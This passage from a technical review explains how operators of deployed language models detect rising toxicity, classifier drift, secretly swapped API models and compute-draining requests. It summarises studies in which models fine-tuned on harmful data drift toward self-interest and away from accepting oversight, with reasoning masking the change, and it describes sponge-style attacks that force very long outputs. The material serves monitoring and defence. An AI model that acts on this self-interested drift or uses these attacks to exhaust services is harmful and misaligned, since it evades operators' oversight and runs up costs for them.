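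| Rise in standard deviations | Toxicity rate | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0.10% | 465 days | 370 days |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 38 days | 155 days |
| 1 | 0.19% | 10.4 days | 43.9 days |
| 2 | 0.28% | 4.0 days | 6.3 days |
| 3 | 0.38% | 2.6 days | 2.0 days |
| 5 | 0.56% | 1.7 days | 1.0 day |

At the chatbot's rise of 1.08 standard deviations, the CUSUM takes nine or ten days to raise an alert. The three-standard-deviation rule takes 31 to 36 days, depending on whether the calculation allows for the slightly larger variation at the higher rate. In one case out of ten, it would take more than ten weeks. With 20 additional toxic answers a day, users would receive about 180 of them before the alert with the CUSUM and more than 600 with the three-standard-deviation rule.

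CUSUM does this with fewer false alarms. An operator who watches only for rises gets even fewer, one every 931 days on average, according to tables from the statistics software company SAS. The older rule detects large jumps faster, as the bottom of the table shows, and factories often use the two together, according to the textbook.

In principle, CUSUM is hard to improve on by much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) recounts that theory sets a minimum average delay for any given false alarm rate, and that CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become rarer. This result assumes that the rule uses the right description of the data before and after the change. The paper also used CUSUM to find the point within a single response where a model begins to make things up. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens, and a version of CUSUM that wrongly assumed bell-shaped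 data took 41.

An operator is more likely to err by using a poor baseline. Fourteen days of data leave the average uncertain by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, normal traffic looks like a small permanent rise, and the average time to a false alarm drops from 931 days to 142 in SAS's table. Underestimating the standard deviation has a similar effect. The textbook recommends widening the limits, which slightly delays the detection of real changes.

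The formula behind the 14.6 flags also assumes that answers are independent, but one hostile conversation can produce several toxic answers. For this reason, Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should model whole histories of interaction. If clustering doubled the variance, comparing two periods would require about 556,000 outputs from each, and the CUSUM would take about 17 days. Operators can partly avoid this problem by measuring the variation between past days instead of calculating it from the number of answers.

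Alarm limits tuned on one model may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to long dialogues with two other models. The CUSUM detected 6 of 18 staged declines in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. The paper also reports that quality began to fall at the first turn of a conversation, so there was no healthy reference period for comparison.

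### Tests that stay valid at every look

Another family of methods limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. These methods imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, answer by answer, that toxicity has risen, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. For the chatbot, each answer flagged by the classifier multiplies the stake by 1.158/1.079, or about 1.073, and each unflagged answer multiplies it by about 0.9992. At the old flagged rate, these gains and losses balance on average, so the expected stake remains 1.

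An **e-process** is a running stake that is never negative and whose expected value never exceeds 1 while nothing has changed. If nothing changes, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm can therefore check the stake after every answer and raise the alarm when it reaches 20. If toxicity doubled on the day the test began, the alarm would come after about 105,000 answers on average, a little over five days.

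This bet needs an exact baseline, which operators rarely have. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) avoid needing one by giving the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model. A classifier scores both answers, and a small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, bets on which scores are more typical of the old version. If the versions produce toxic text equally often and to the same degree, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

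Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least changed versions in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. When they compared each model with itself, fewer than 5% of runs raised an alarm. An auditor can set a tolerance so that a harmless difference in how the model samples its words doesn't count as a change. The test isn't designed to detect very isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase.

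An e-process suits a check with a clear starting point, such as a model update, but is less suited to monitoring for a change that could come at any time. After a month of normal traffic, the stake in the chatbot example would typically have shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of its starting value of 1. If toxicity then doubled, the stake would take about another month to return to 1. CUSUM avoids this delay because its statistic never falls below zero.

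A related method opens a new bet at every step, so one always starts close to the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the stakes of all these bets and raises an alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$. In the ideal case, this guarantees an average of at least $1/\alpha$ observations before a false alarm (1,000 if $\alpha = 0.001$). This is weaker than guaranteeing that a false alarm will probably never happen, but it is realistic for software that runs for years.

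Their version estimates normal behaviour from a small set of past examples. The guarantee then strictly holds only in the limit as that set grows, although 30 examples were enough in their experiments. The bettor can also change what it tests for, which helps when nobody knows in advance how the output will go wrong. On three real datasets, one of them from software that writes up medical consultations, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm rate.

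### What else can move the flagged rate

These rules detect that a signal has changed but don't identify the cause. When the flagged rate changes, three causes are easy to mistake for a worse model.

A change in the mix of users can raise the overall toxicity rate even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's answers go to shoppers, who receive toxic replies 0.05% of the time, and 10% go to members of a gaming forum, who receive them 0.55% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1%. If the forum's share grows to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 0.2%, although the rate for each group is the same. The alert is correct because more people are reading abuse, but going back to last month's model would not lower the rate.

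Tests of whether the inputs have changed can help, but they are easy to misread. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as standard in commercial monitoring tools. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 20,000 toxicity scores from each of two days, it detects a gap of about 1.4 percentage points anywhere in the distribution, even one caused by a trivial shift among polite answers. If the toxicity rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the distribution would move by only about 0.1 points, so the test would almost certainly miss the increase.

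The classifier can change too, for instance when its supplier releases a new version. In the chatbot example, a fall in specificity from 99.00% to 98.92% raises the flagged rate by the same amount as a doubling of toxicity. New users can have the same effect without an update if the classifier misjudges their slang more often. Lee and colleagues show that an old labelled sample can still correct the flagged rate after true toxicity has changed, but only while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

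Traffic also varies with the hour, the weekday and the season. Comparing a Sunday with earlier Sundays removes much of the weekly pattern, but an operator needs more than a year of data to do the same for Christmas. With a fixed limit, false alarms are more likely on days with fewer answers, even if behaviour doesn't change. A limit of 1.3% is about three standard deviations above the baseline on a day with 20,000 answers. On a Sunday with 5,000 answers, the same limit is only about one and a half standard deviations above it, so about one normal Sunday in fifteen would set off the alert.

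Sending the model a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals prevents changes in users or season from affecting the comparison. It also requires far fewer answers than monitoring live traffic if the prompts tend to provoke abuse. If 10% of the answers to such prompts are toxic, the chatbot's classifier can detect a doubling to 20% with about 280 answers per run, compared with 278,000 from live traffic. But a fixed set can't reveal faults in situations it doesn't cover, and a doubling on provocative prompts needn't mean a doubling for ordinary customers.

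The operator can check the classifier by rescoring a saved set of old answers. The text is the same, so any lasting difference in the scores comes from the classifier. Together with human labels on a sample of live answers, these checks distinguish most of the explanations for a rise in the flagged rate.

| Cause of the rise | New answers to fixed prompts | Old answers scored again | Toxicity found by people in live answers |
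|---|---|---|---|
| The model got worse | More flags | No change | Rises |
| The mix of users changed | No change | No change | Rises if the new users receive more abuse |
| The classifier changed | More flags | More flags | No change |
| Seasonal traffic | No change | No change | May rise, then fall back |

A random sample of 1,000 of the chatbot's answers would contain only about one toxic answer, so it is far more efficient for people to label the flagged answers. Of these, 7.4% would be toxic before the toxic rate doubled and 13.8% after, a difference that takes only about 360 labels per period to detect. If false flags had caused the rise in flags instead, the share of flagged answers that are toxic would fall, and the number of toxic answers confirmed each day would stay near 16.

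Labelling only flagged answers doesn't measure what the classifier misses, which is about one in every 5,000 unflagged answers. Mixing in some unflagged answers gives at least a chance of noticing if that rate becomes much higher, and keeps the labellers from assuming that every answer is suspect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a form that displayed the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

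### Why token counts need different treatment

The flagged rate is a share of many yes-or-no results, so its daily values follow a bell curve fairly closely. Token counts for single requests don't, because most requests are small and a few are very large. Those few distort both the mean and the standard deviation.

Suppose that 995 of 1,000 requests use 1,000 tokens each and five use 200,000 each. The mean is about 2,000 tokens and the standard deviation about 14,000, so a limit set three standard deviations above the mean is about 44,000. A request that used 40,000 tokens, forty times the typical amount, would not raise an alert, because the five largest requests have raised the limit.

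Taking logarithms reduces the problem because it turns equal multiples into equal steps, so going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. In the same example, a limit of three standard deviations on the logarithms corresponds to about 3,150 tokens, which the request for 40,000 clearly exceeds. The textbook chapter describes a similar method by Hawkins, who took the square root of each value's distance from the average. The results stay close to a bell curve even when the original values include many extremes.

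Quantiles can be used whatever the shape of the data. The median is the value that half of all requests fall below, and the 99th percentile is the value that 99% fall below. An operator can compare today's quantiles with the baseline's, or track the share of requests above the baseline's 99th percentile, which is normally about 1%. Each request is either above that value or not, so a CUSUM works on this share as it does on flags.

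But quantiles don't reflect the size of the very largest requests. If the five largest requests in the example grew from 200,000 tokens to two million, the median and the 99th percentile would both stay at 1,000, but the bill would rise almost sixfold. An operator also needs the total for each account.

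## Experiments on detecting harmful or changed output

Researchers measure detection rates by testing monitors on labelled text or on models they have deliberately changed. These monitors range from ones that cut off a single response to ones that check whether a provider has altered its model.

### Raising an alarm while the model is writing

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple monitor. After each step of the output, a second model, the verifier, estimates how likely the output is to be safe. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold $\lambda$, and the application can then stop the response or pass it to a person.

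A higher threshold catches more harmful responses but also interrupts more harmless ones. To choose it, the operator runs the verifier on $n$ responses that people have labelled safe. For each possible threshold, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of these responses that would have set off the alarm at some step. A method called **conformal risk control** then selects

$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon\right\},$$

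where $\epsilon$ is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept.

With 999 safe responses and a limit of 5%, the formula allows 49 false alarms among them, because (49 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.05. The extra 1 counts the next, unseen response as a false alarm. This makes the method cautious when data are scarce. With 99 safe responses, it allows only four false alarms, and with fewer than 19, no threshold meets the limit.

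This works because the next safe response, if it comes from the same source as the 999 others, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by their lowest scores. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing among the 50 lowest, where it would set off the alarm. This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that holds for all but a small share of those sets, but it needs a lower threshold and usually more data.

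They compared both versions with the e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor by Sadhuka and colleagues. It trains a separate estimator for each step, which uses all the scores so far to estimate whether a response is more like the failures or the successes in the calibration data. The resulting ratio is an e-process. One version of the e-valuator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, and another sets the limit from additional successful responses.

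One experiment used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitors had to detect wrong solutions before the model finished writing them. Every monitor stayed within its false alarm limit except the $1/\alpha$ version of the e-valuator, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral. That version also detected the most wrong solutions at strict limits. The single thresholds raised their alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The delay measure includes only the wrong solutions that a monitor detected, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

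Detection of harmful output depended heavily on the verifier. For FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, the researchers used a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on it to recognise harm token by token, and the detection rate was close to 1. For conversations in which Anthropic's red team had tried to provoke a model, they used Llama Guard, Meta's general-purpose safety classifier, and the detection rate stayed below 0.8. The specialised training probably explains part of the gap, but long conversations may also be harder to judge than single exchanges.

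A test on the Mistral solutions isolates the effect of the score better, because only the score changed. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own tokens, which take very little computation to obtain. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the detection rate fell from more than 0.9 to around 0.5, a much larger difference than any choice of alarm rule made.

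The same calibration can limit the share of harmful responses that the monitor misses, which the e-valuator can't do. Limiting this share requires labelled harmful responses and can produce many false alarms.

If each of the shop's 20,000 daily answers were a separate conversation, a 5% limit on false alarms would let the monitor interrupt about 1,000 harmless answers a day to catch fewer than 20 toxic ones. A 0.1% limit would allow only about 20 harmless interruptions, but it would need at least 999 safe examples for calibration and would probably detect a much smaller share of toxic answers. The shop could still use the 5% limit if an alarm only sent the answer to a better classifier. It could also feed the daily number of alarms into a CUSUM to detect a trend.

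### When live data stop resembling the calibration data

The ranking argument works only if new responses come from the same source as the calibration responses, an assumption called exchangeability. Drift violates this assumption. If customers start swearing about late Christmas deliveries, the verifier may give harmless conversations lower scores, and more than 5% of them may set off the alarm. A model update could also make harmful answers more polite and raise their scores. The monitor would then miss more of them, with no rise in false alarms to warn the operator.

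*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that, on new kinds of prompts, a harmfulness score could still rank harmful prompts above benign ones even though a threshold chosen on the old data failed. In that case, an operator can keep using the classifier without retraining it by labeling a new sample and moving the threshold.

It is hard to know when to do so. Xie suggests running change detection on the same scores that the calibration uses. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does something similar, applying sequential tests to a safety classifier's output. In its experiments the reference prompts were benign and the new ones mostly harmful, so an alarm could mean only that more people were asking for harmful things. The experiments measured how well the tests detect a change in scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate.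 The operator would still need labels to find that out.

### Drift monitors for toxic comments

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of drift monitor on comments written by people. Each monitor compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch. One looks for changes in the text itself, using short sequences of characters, and another tracks attacks on people's identity. The other three track how uncertain the toxicity classifier is, how much toxicity it predicts and how many toxic comments it misses. If any monitor exceeds its limit, the system updates the classifier.

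In one experiment, the classifier learned from earlier comments in Civil Comments, a labelled collection of online comments, and then scored 6,500 comments from 2017. In a harder experiment, it learned from another collection, Jigsaw, and scored 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that is difficult for classifiers. The seven measurements below belong to the five kinds of monitor.

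| Change from the reference batch | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distribution | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rate of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033 (alert) | No data |
| Mean identity-attack score | Yes | +0.031 (alert) | No data |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alert) |
| Mean toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alert) |
| Flagged rate | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alert) |
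| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | Yes | +0.012 (alert) | +0.131 (alert) |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a general measure of text drift isn't enough, since it never reached its limit of 0.30. The column on labels also shows that only the monitors that need human labels raised an alert on Civil Comments. A live system without labels would have raised no alert there, even though its classifier was missing more toxic comments. Monitors without labels did work on DynaHate, but that shift was much larger.

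Xin and colleagues suggest that live systems use delayed human reviews, disagreement between models or lists of risky words in place of immediate labels, but their own experiments use the true labels. *CorrectGuard* (2026) offers a partial alternative by training a model to predict when a guardrail is wrong. This model recognised some errors on datasets it had not seen in training, but it generally helped less when the guardrail was more accurate.

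The data also contained far more toxicity than most chatbots produce. The published figures imply that half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic. If 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are toxic, toxic answers that the classifier misses can make up at most 0.1% of all answers. The monitor for missed toxicity had a limit of 0.5%, so it would never raise an alert. The experiments also didn't measure a false alarm rate, which would require many batches without drift.

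Updating the classifier with 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly because it was likely to get them wrong, raised its sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.88 on Civil Comments and from 0.71 to 0.85 on DynaHate. Its accuracy on DynaHate reached only 60%, when calling every comment in the test set toxic would have been right about 55% of the time. Whether choosing examples this way works better than choosing them at random is less clear, because the reported error rates on Civil Comments imply that the test set was 50% toxic for one method and 33% toxic for the other, although both supposedly used the same set.

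### Languages, dialects and newer models

A toxicity classifier's accuracy on English benchmarks does not reliably predict its accuracy in other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that safety methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training text or complex word forms.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) gives one of the better results. In one test, its classifier, OmniTOX, was trained only on English and Spanish and reached an average AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages. The **AUC** is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

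An AUC of 0.82 is useful for sorting texts but weak for monitoring rare harm. If the scores of toxic and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with this AUC catches only about 15% of toxic texts when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. To detect a doubling of the chatbot's toxicity from 0.1% to 0.2%, the shop would need about 8 million answers per period, compared with 278,000 with the earlier classifier. At 20,000 answers a day, collecting 8 million would take more than a year.

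*Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in six of seven low-resource languages, translating a text and running an ordinary classifier on it worked better than asking a language model to judge it. An operator with customers in several languages should at least label a sample in each and track each language's flagged rate separately.

The usual concern with dialects and minority groups is false flags. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when it didn't mention race. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it as harmful, while Gemma-2-9B did not. One sentence doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows how the share of text flagged could rise because more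 gay customers were talking about their lives.

Classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar material in English. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a harmful-prompt classifier built on Llama-8B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 93.1 on familiar data to 79.1 when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guardrail model did worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks, by at least 6.5 percentage points.

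These results concern new prompts and comments, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a newer model writes the answers. A newer model may produce fewer insults and more harmful answers in fluent, reasonable-sounding prose, which are difficult to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a classifier on medical answers that another team had written to be subtly harmful. The classifier recognised 77% of them and labelled all the correct answers safe.

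### Measuring small changes in a model's behaviour

Kaplan wanted to measure "disposition drift", meaning changes in stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Kaplan first put every question to the same model twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Across 40 model set-ups, the two rates of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The confidence intervals wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5% false alarm rate.

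Most of the variation came from the models' own randomness. When the classifier scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Asking more questions is therefore better than looking for a more consistent classifier. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on accepting oversight, each in six wordings, and added 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, so the analysis treats each question as a single piece of evidence.

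To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. Because any fine-tuning can change behaviour, Kaplan compared the other versions of each model with the one trained only on correct answers.

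On self-interest, the smallest change that Kaplan's method would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a fall in Qwen's refusals from 87% to 79% after training on correct advice was too small to distinguish reliably from noise. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

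A single overall score would not have revealed the harmful training. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies in a version of Qwen trained only on harmful answers. The overall rate of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so the change could have been chance. But the rate fell by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for accepting oversight, although the second result was borderline. If the other five tendencies don't change, falls of that size lower the overall rate by only about 5 points, which is too little for a run of that size to detect reliably. Because Kaplan had chosen these two tendencies after seeing the results, the main experiments used new questions, and the fall in self-interest was smaller but still clear, at 12 points.

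Reasoning also hid much of the drift. The table gives the change in Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model looked normal with reasoning on, but its rate of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42% when Kaplan switched reasoning off. An operator might turn reasoning off to save tokens, so it makes sense to run the fixed test prompts with reasoning on and off.

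Kaplan argues that the classifier doesn't need to be especially accurate, because its mistakes cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. That is true, but the test for noise can't prove that they stay the same, because both sets of answers came from one model. A new version that writes in a different style could lead the classifier to make different mistakes. People need to label some answers from both versions, as with corrections to the flagged rate.

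### Detecting a changed model from outside

Many operators use a model through a provider's API, the interface their software sends requests to, and can't inspect the model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why regularly running a benchmark and checking for a lower score is a poor way to detect a quantized model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save money. A quantized model's score can be very close to the original's, and few auditors can afford enough runs to tell the two apart. A lower score may also come from a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

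Cheaper methods examine very short replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hourly checks of token probabilities that need only the letter "x" as a prompt. The checks detected small, deliberate changes to five open models with an AUC of 0.915, for $0.14 a year. A mathematics benchmark reached 0.878 for $332, and a comparison of longer replies reached 0.670 for $146. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the token probabilities.

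*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but for a few inputs two tokens are almost tied and the reply varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two replies stops appearing. The researchers found at least one such input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On nine open models, fifteen single-token requests per check gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

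In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests per check and added up the evidence over time. They detected changes in model family, model version, serving software and quantization at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting when a company that resells access to a model secretly supplies a cheaper one. The test asks the model 250 times to choose from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences, so the test compares how often the model picks each option with how often the genuine model picked it in stored answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that stops as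 soon as the evidence is strong enough.

| Method | Requests | Cost | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year | AUC 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 per check | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC 0.90 |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800 per check | Not stated | Most changes found at the next check |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 per audit | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | More than 99.5% of decisions correct for four models |
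| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | About 28 to 68 on average | Not stated | More than 99% of substitutions detected, 1% of temperature changes |

Only one in 16 of the cases behind the 99.5% figure involved the genuine model, so the figure is compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 8%. Harmless changes to a model's settings can also cause false alarms. When Miao and colleagues kept the genuine Claude model but made minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, up to 31% of audits reported a mismatch. With DeepSeek, at least 99% of audits reported a mismatch after moderate changes, such as asking for brief answers. A reseller that adds its own instructions could therefore fail the audit while supplying the right model.

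Quantization is still hard to detect with some methods. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of the three tests reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, although Leshin and colleagues detected an 8-bit version of Qwen.

### Staged drift and real shifts

Researchers who stage a change know what they changed and when, and keep everything else the same, so they can calculate a detection rate. That rate applies only to changes of the same kind and size. Kaplan's strongest results came from training data that was mostly harmful, which few operators would use by accident. The tests that produced the two AUC figures for APIs include changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Changes that small are closer to a routine update, but most of them do no harm.

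Real systems also vary in ways that an experiment can exclude. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the method could detect. Operators rarely know which server answered a request. Leshin and colleagues monitored one model at several providers in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, detected none. An alert that fires at nearly every check is useless, so each endpoint needs its own baseline. False alarm rates measured in the laboratory therefore probably underestimate those in live use.

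The AUC figures average over every possible alarm limit, so they don't show how well a check works at any particular limit. An hourly check with a false alarm rate of 1% would give about 88 false alarms a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored live endpoints and reported a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Nobody knows how many real changes this strict rule misses. The rule also compared 24 hourly replies with the previous 24, so an alert could come many hours after a change.

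Live monitoring tests detection methods on real changes, but researchers can seldom confirm those changes. The same researchers asked four providers about some of the likely changes they had detected. Two didn't answer and two wouldn't give details. Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. A provider also confirmed one change detected by Leshin and colleagues, which occurred when it moved to different hardware after a machine failed. These two cases show that the methods can detect real changes, but they are too few to establish a detection rate, and neither involved harmful output.

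## Experiments on abnormal compute use

A model can also use fifty times the usual computation to give an inoffensive answer. Researchers have deliberately sent requests that cause this to measure how much computation they use, how far they slow a server, and which limits and detectors help.

### Why request counts miss the problem

A language model reads its whole input in one pass but writes its output one token at a time, and every new token takes another pass through the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, explain that computing time, memory use and cost therefore grow with the length of the output. Memory matters because the server keeps intermediate results for every token until the response ends, which leaves less room for other users' requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

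$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}}),$$

where the three lengths are the numbers of input, reasoning and answer tokens, and $\kappa$ is the cost per token.

A limit on requests per minute doesn't restrict any of these lengths. At ten requests a minute, which Li and colleagues give as a common limit, an account can generate 8,000 tokens a minute if each response has 800 tokens, or 200,000 if each has 20,000. Token use per request varies even more with agents, because one request can lead to many model calls, each of which resends the accumulated history. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that agents solving programming tasks used over 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

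The formula assigns every token the same price, but providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), a study of coding agents, output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost, because the agents reread most of their input from a cheap cache. Bai and colleagues tested other models and found that input tokens drove the cost even with caching. Using fewer tokens can also raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. A cost alert should therefore multiply the number of tokens of each kind by their price.

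A **denial of service** makes a service slow or unavailable, while a **denial of wallet**, or economic denial of service, leaves it running but runs up a ruinous bill. OWASP's category of unbounded consumption includes both, according to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026). Who loses money depends on the contract. If users pay a flat subscription, the provider bears the extra cost, but a shop that buys tokens for its chatbot pays for all the text its visitors make the model generate.

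### One surge, three ways of spreading it

Suppose the shop has grown, and its chatbot now answers 100,000 requests a day with an average of 800 output tokens each, or 80 million tokens a day. One day it also receives 200 hostile requests that produce 20,000 tokens each. These raise the number of requests by 0.2% but add 4 million output tokens, an increase of 5%. At $10 per million output tokens, the daily bill goes from $800 to $840.

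An alert on the daily total could easily miss this surge. If the total normally has a standard deviation of 5%, the surge raises it by one standard deviation. If the surge recurred every day, the three-standard-deviation rule would take about 44 days on average to detect it, and a CUSUM would take about ten. Real traffic may be more erratic. *Tropical* (2026) found that the number of tokens arriving at one commercial service was highly unpredictable over short periods.

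Counting tokens per account works much better, at least against an attacker with one account. If 20,000 customers each send five requests a day, a typical customer uses 4,000 output tokens. The shop could set an alert at 100,000 tokens, 25 times the typical use. An attacker with one account reaches that number on the fifth request. The table shows how the result changes with the number of accounts, assuming that the alert also blocks the account.

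| Hostile accounts | Planned tokens per account | Per-account alert | Hostile tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | Fires on the fifth request | 100,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | Fires on each account's fifth request | 2,000,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | Doesn't fire | 4,000,000 |

Lowering the alert threshold to 20,000 tokens would catch the 200 accounts, but it would also catch 200 ordinary customers if one in a hundred uses that much in a day. A better signal in this case is the number of very long responses across the whole service. Suppose 100 responses a day normally exceed 15,000 tokens, and the attack raises that number to 300, however many accounts take part. Chance alone would give the normal count a standard deviation of about 10. Even if the standard deviation is really 50, the rise of 200 is four standard deviations, so an alert would fire on the first day. The shop therefore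 needs two signals, one for each account's use and one for long responses across the whole service.

Production data support keeping separate baselines. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and Standhartinger, 2026) studied a year of traffic from one provider and found patterns among users and models that usually don't show in the totals. *FineServe* (2026) found that the distribution of input lengths has a different shape for each kind of task, so a baseline from customer service would not suit a writing assistant.

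### From sponge examples to reasoning models

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs that sharply increase the energy a neural network uses. Other researchers soon made translation systems write up to their maximum length, and later work moved to chatbots, reasoning models and agents, according to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The survey distinguishes overthinking, in which the model stays on the subject but writes far more than the task needs, from unbounded drift, in which it strays from the subject and may repeat itself without stopping. Software can recognise repeated text fairly easily, but a long and relevant chain of reasoning looks much like legitimate work.

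In ThinkTrap, Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2. They used 20-token inputs to get every model to write about 4,000 tokens, the test's limit. The researchers then ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten hostile requests a minute, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Each request took around four minutes of computation, so requests arrived much faster than the server could finish them. After 80 requests, the memory was full and many requests failed.

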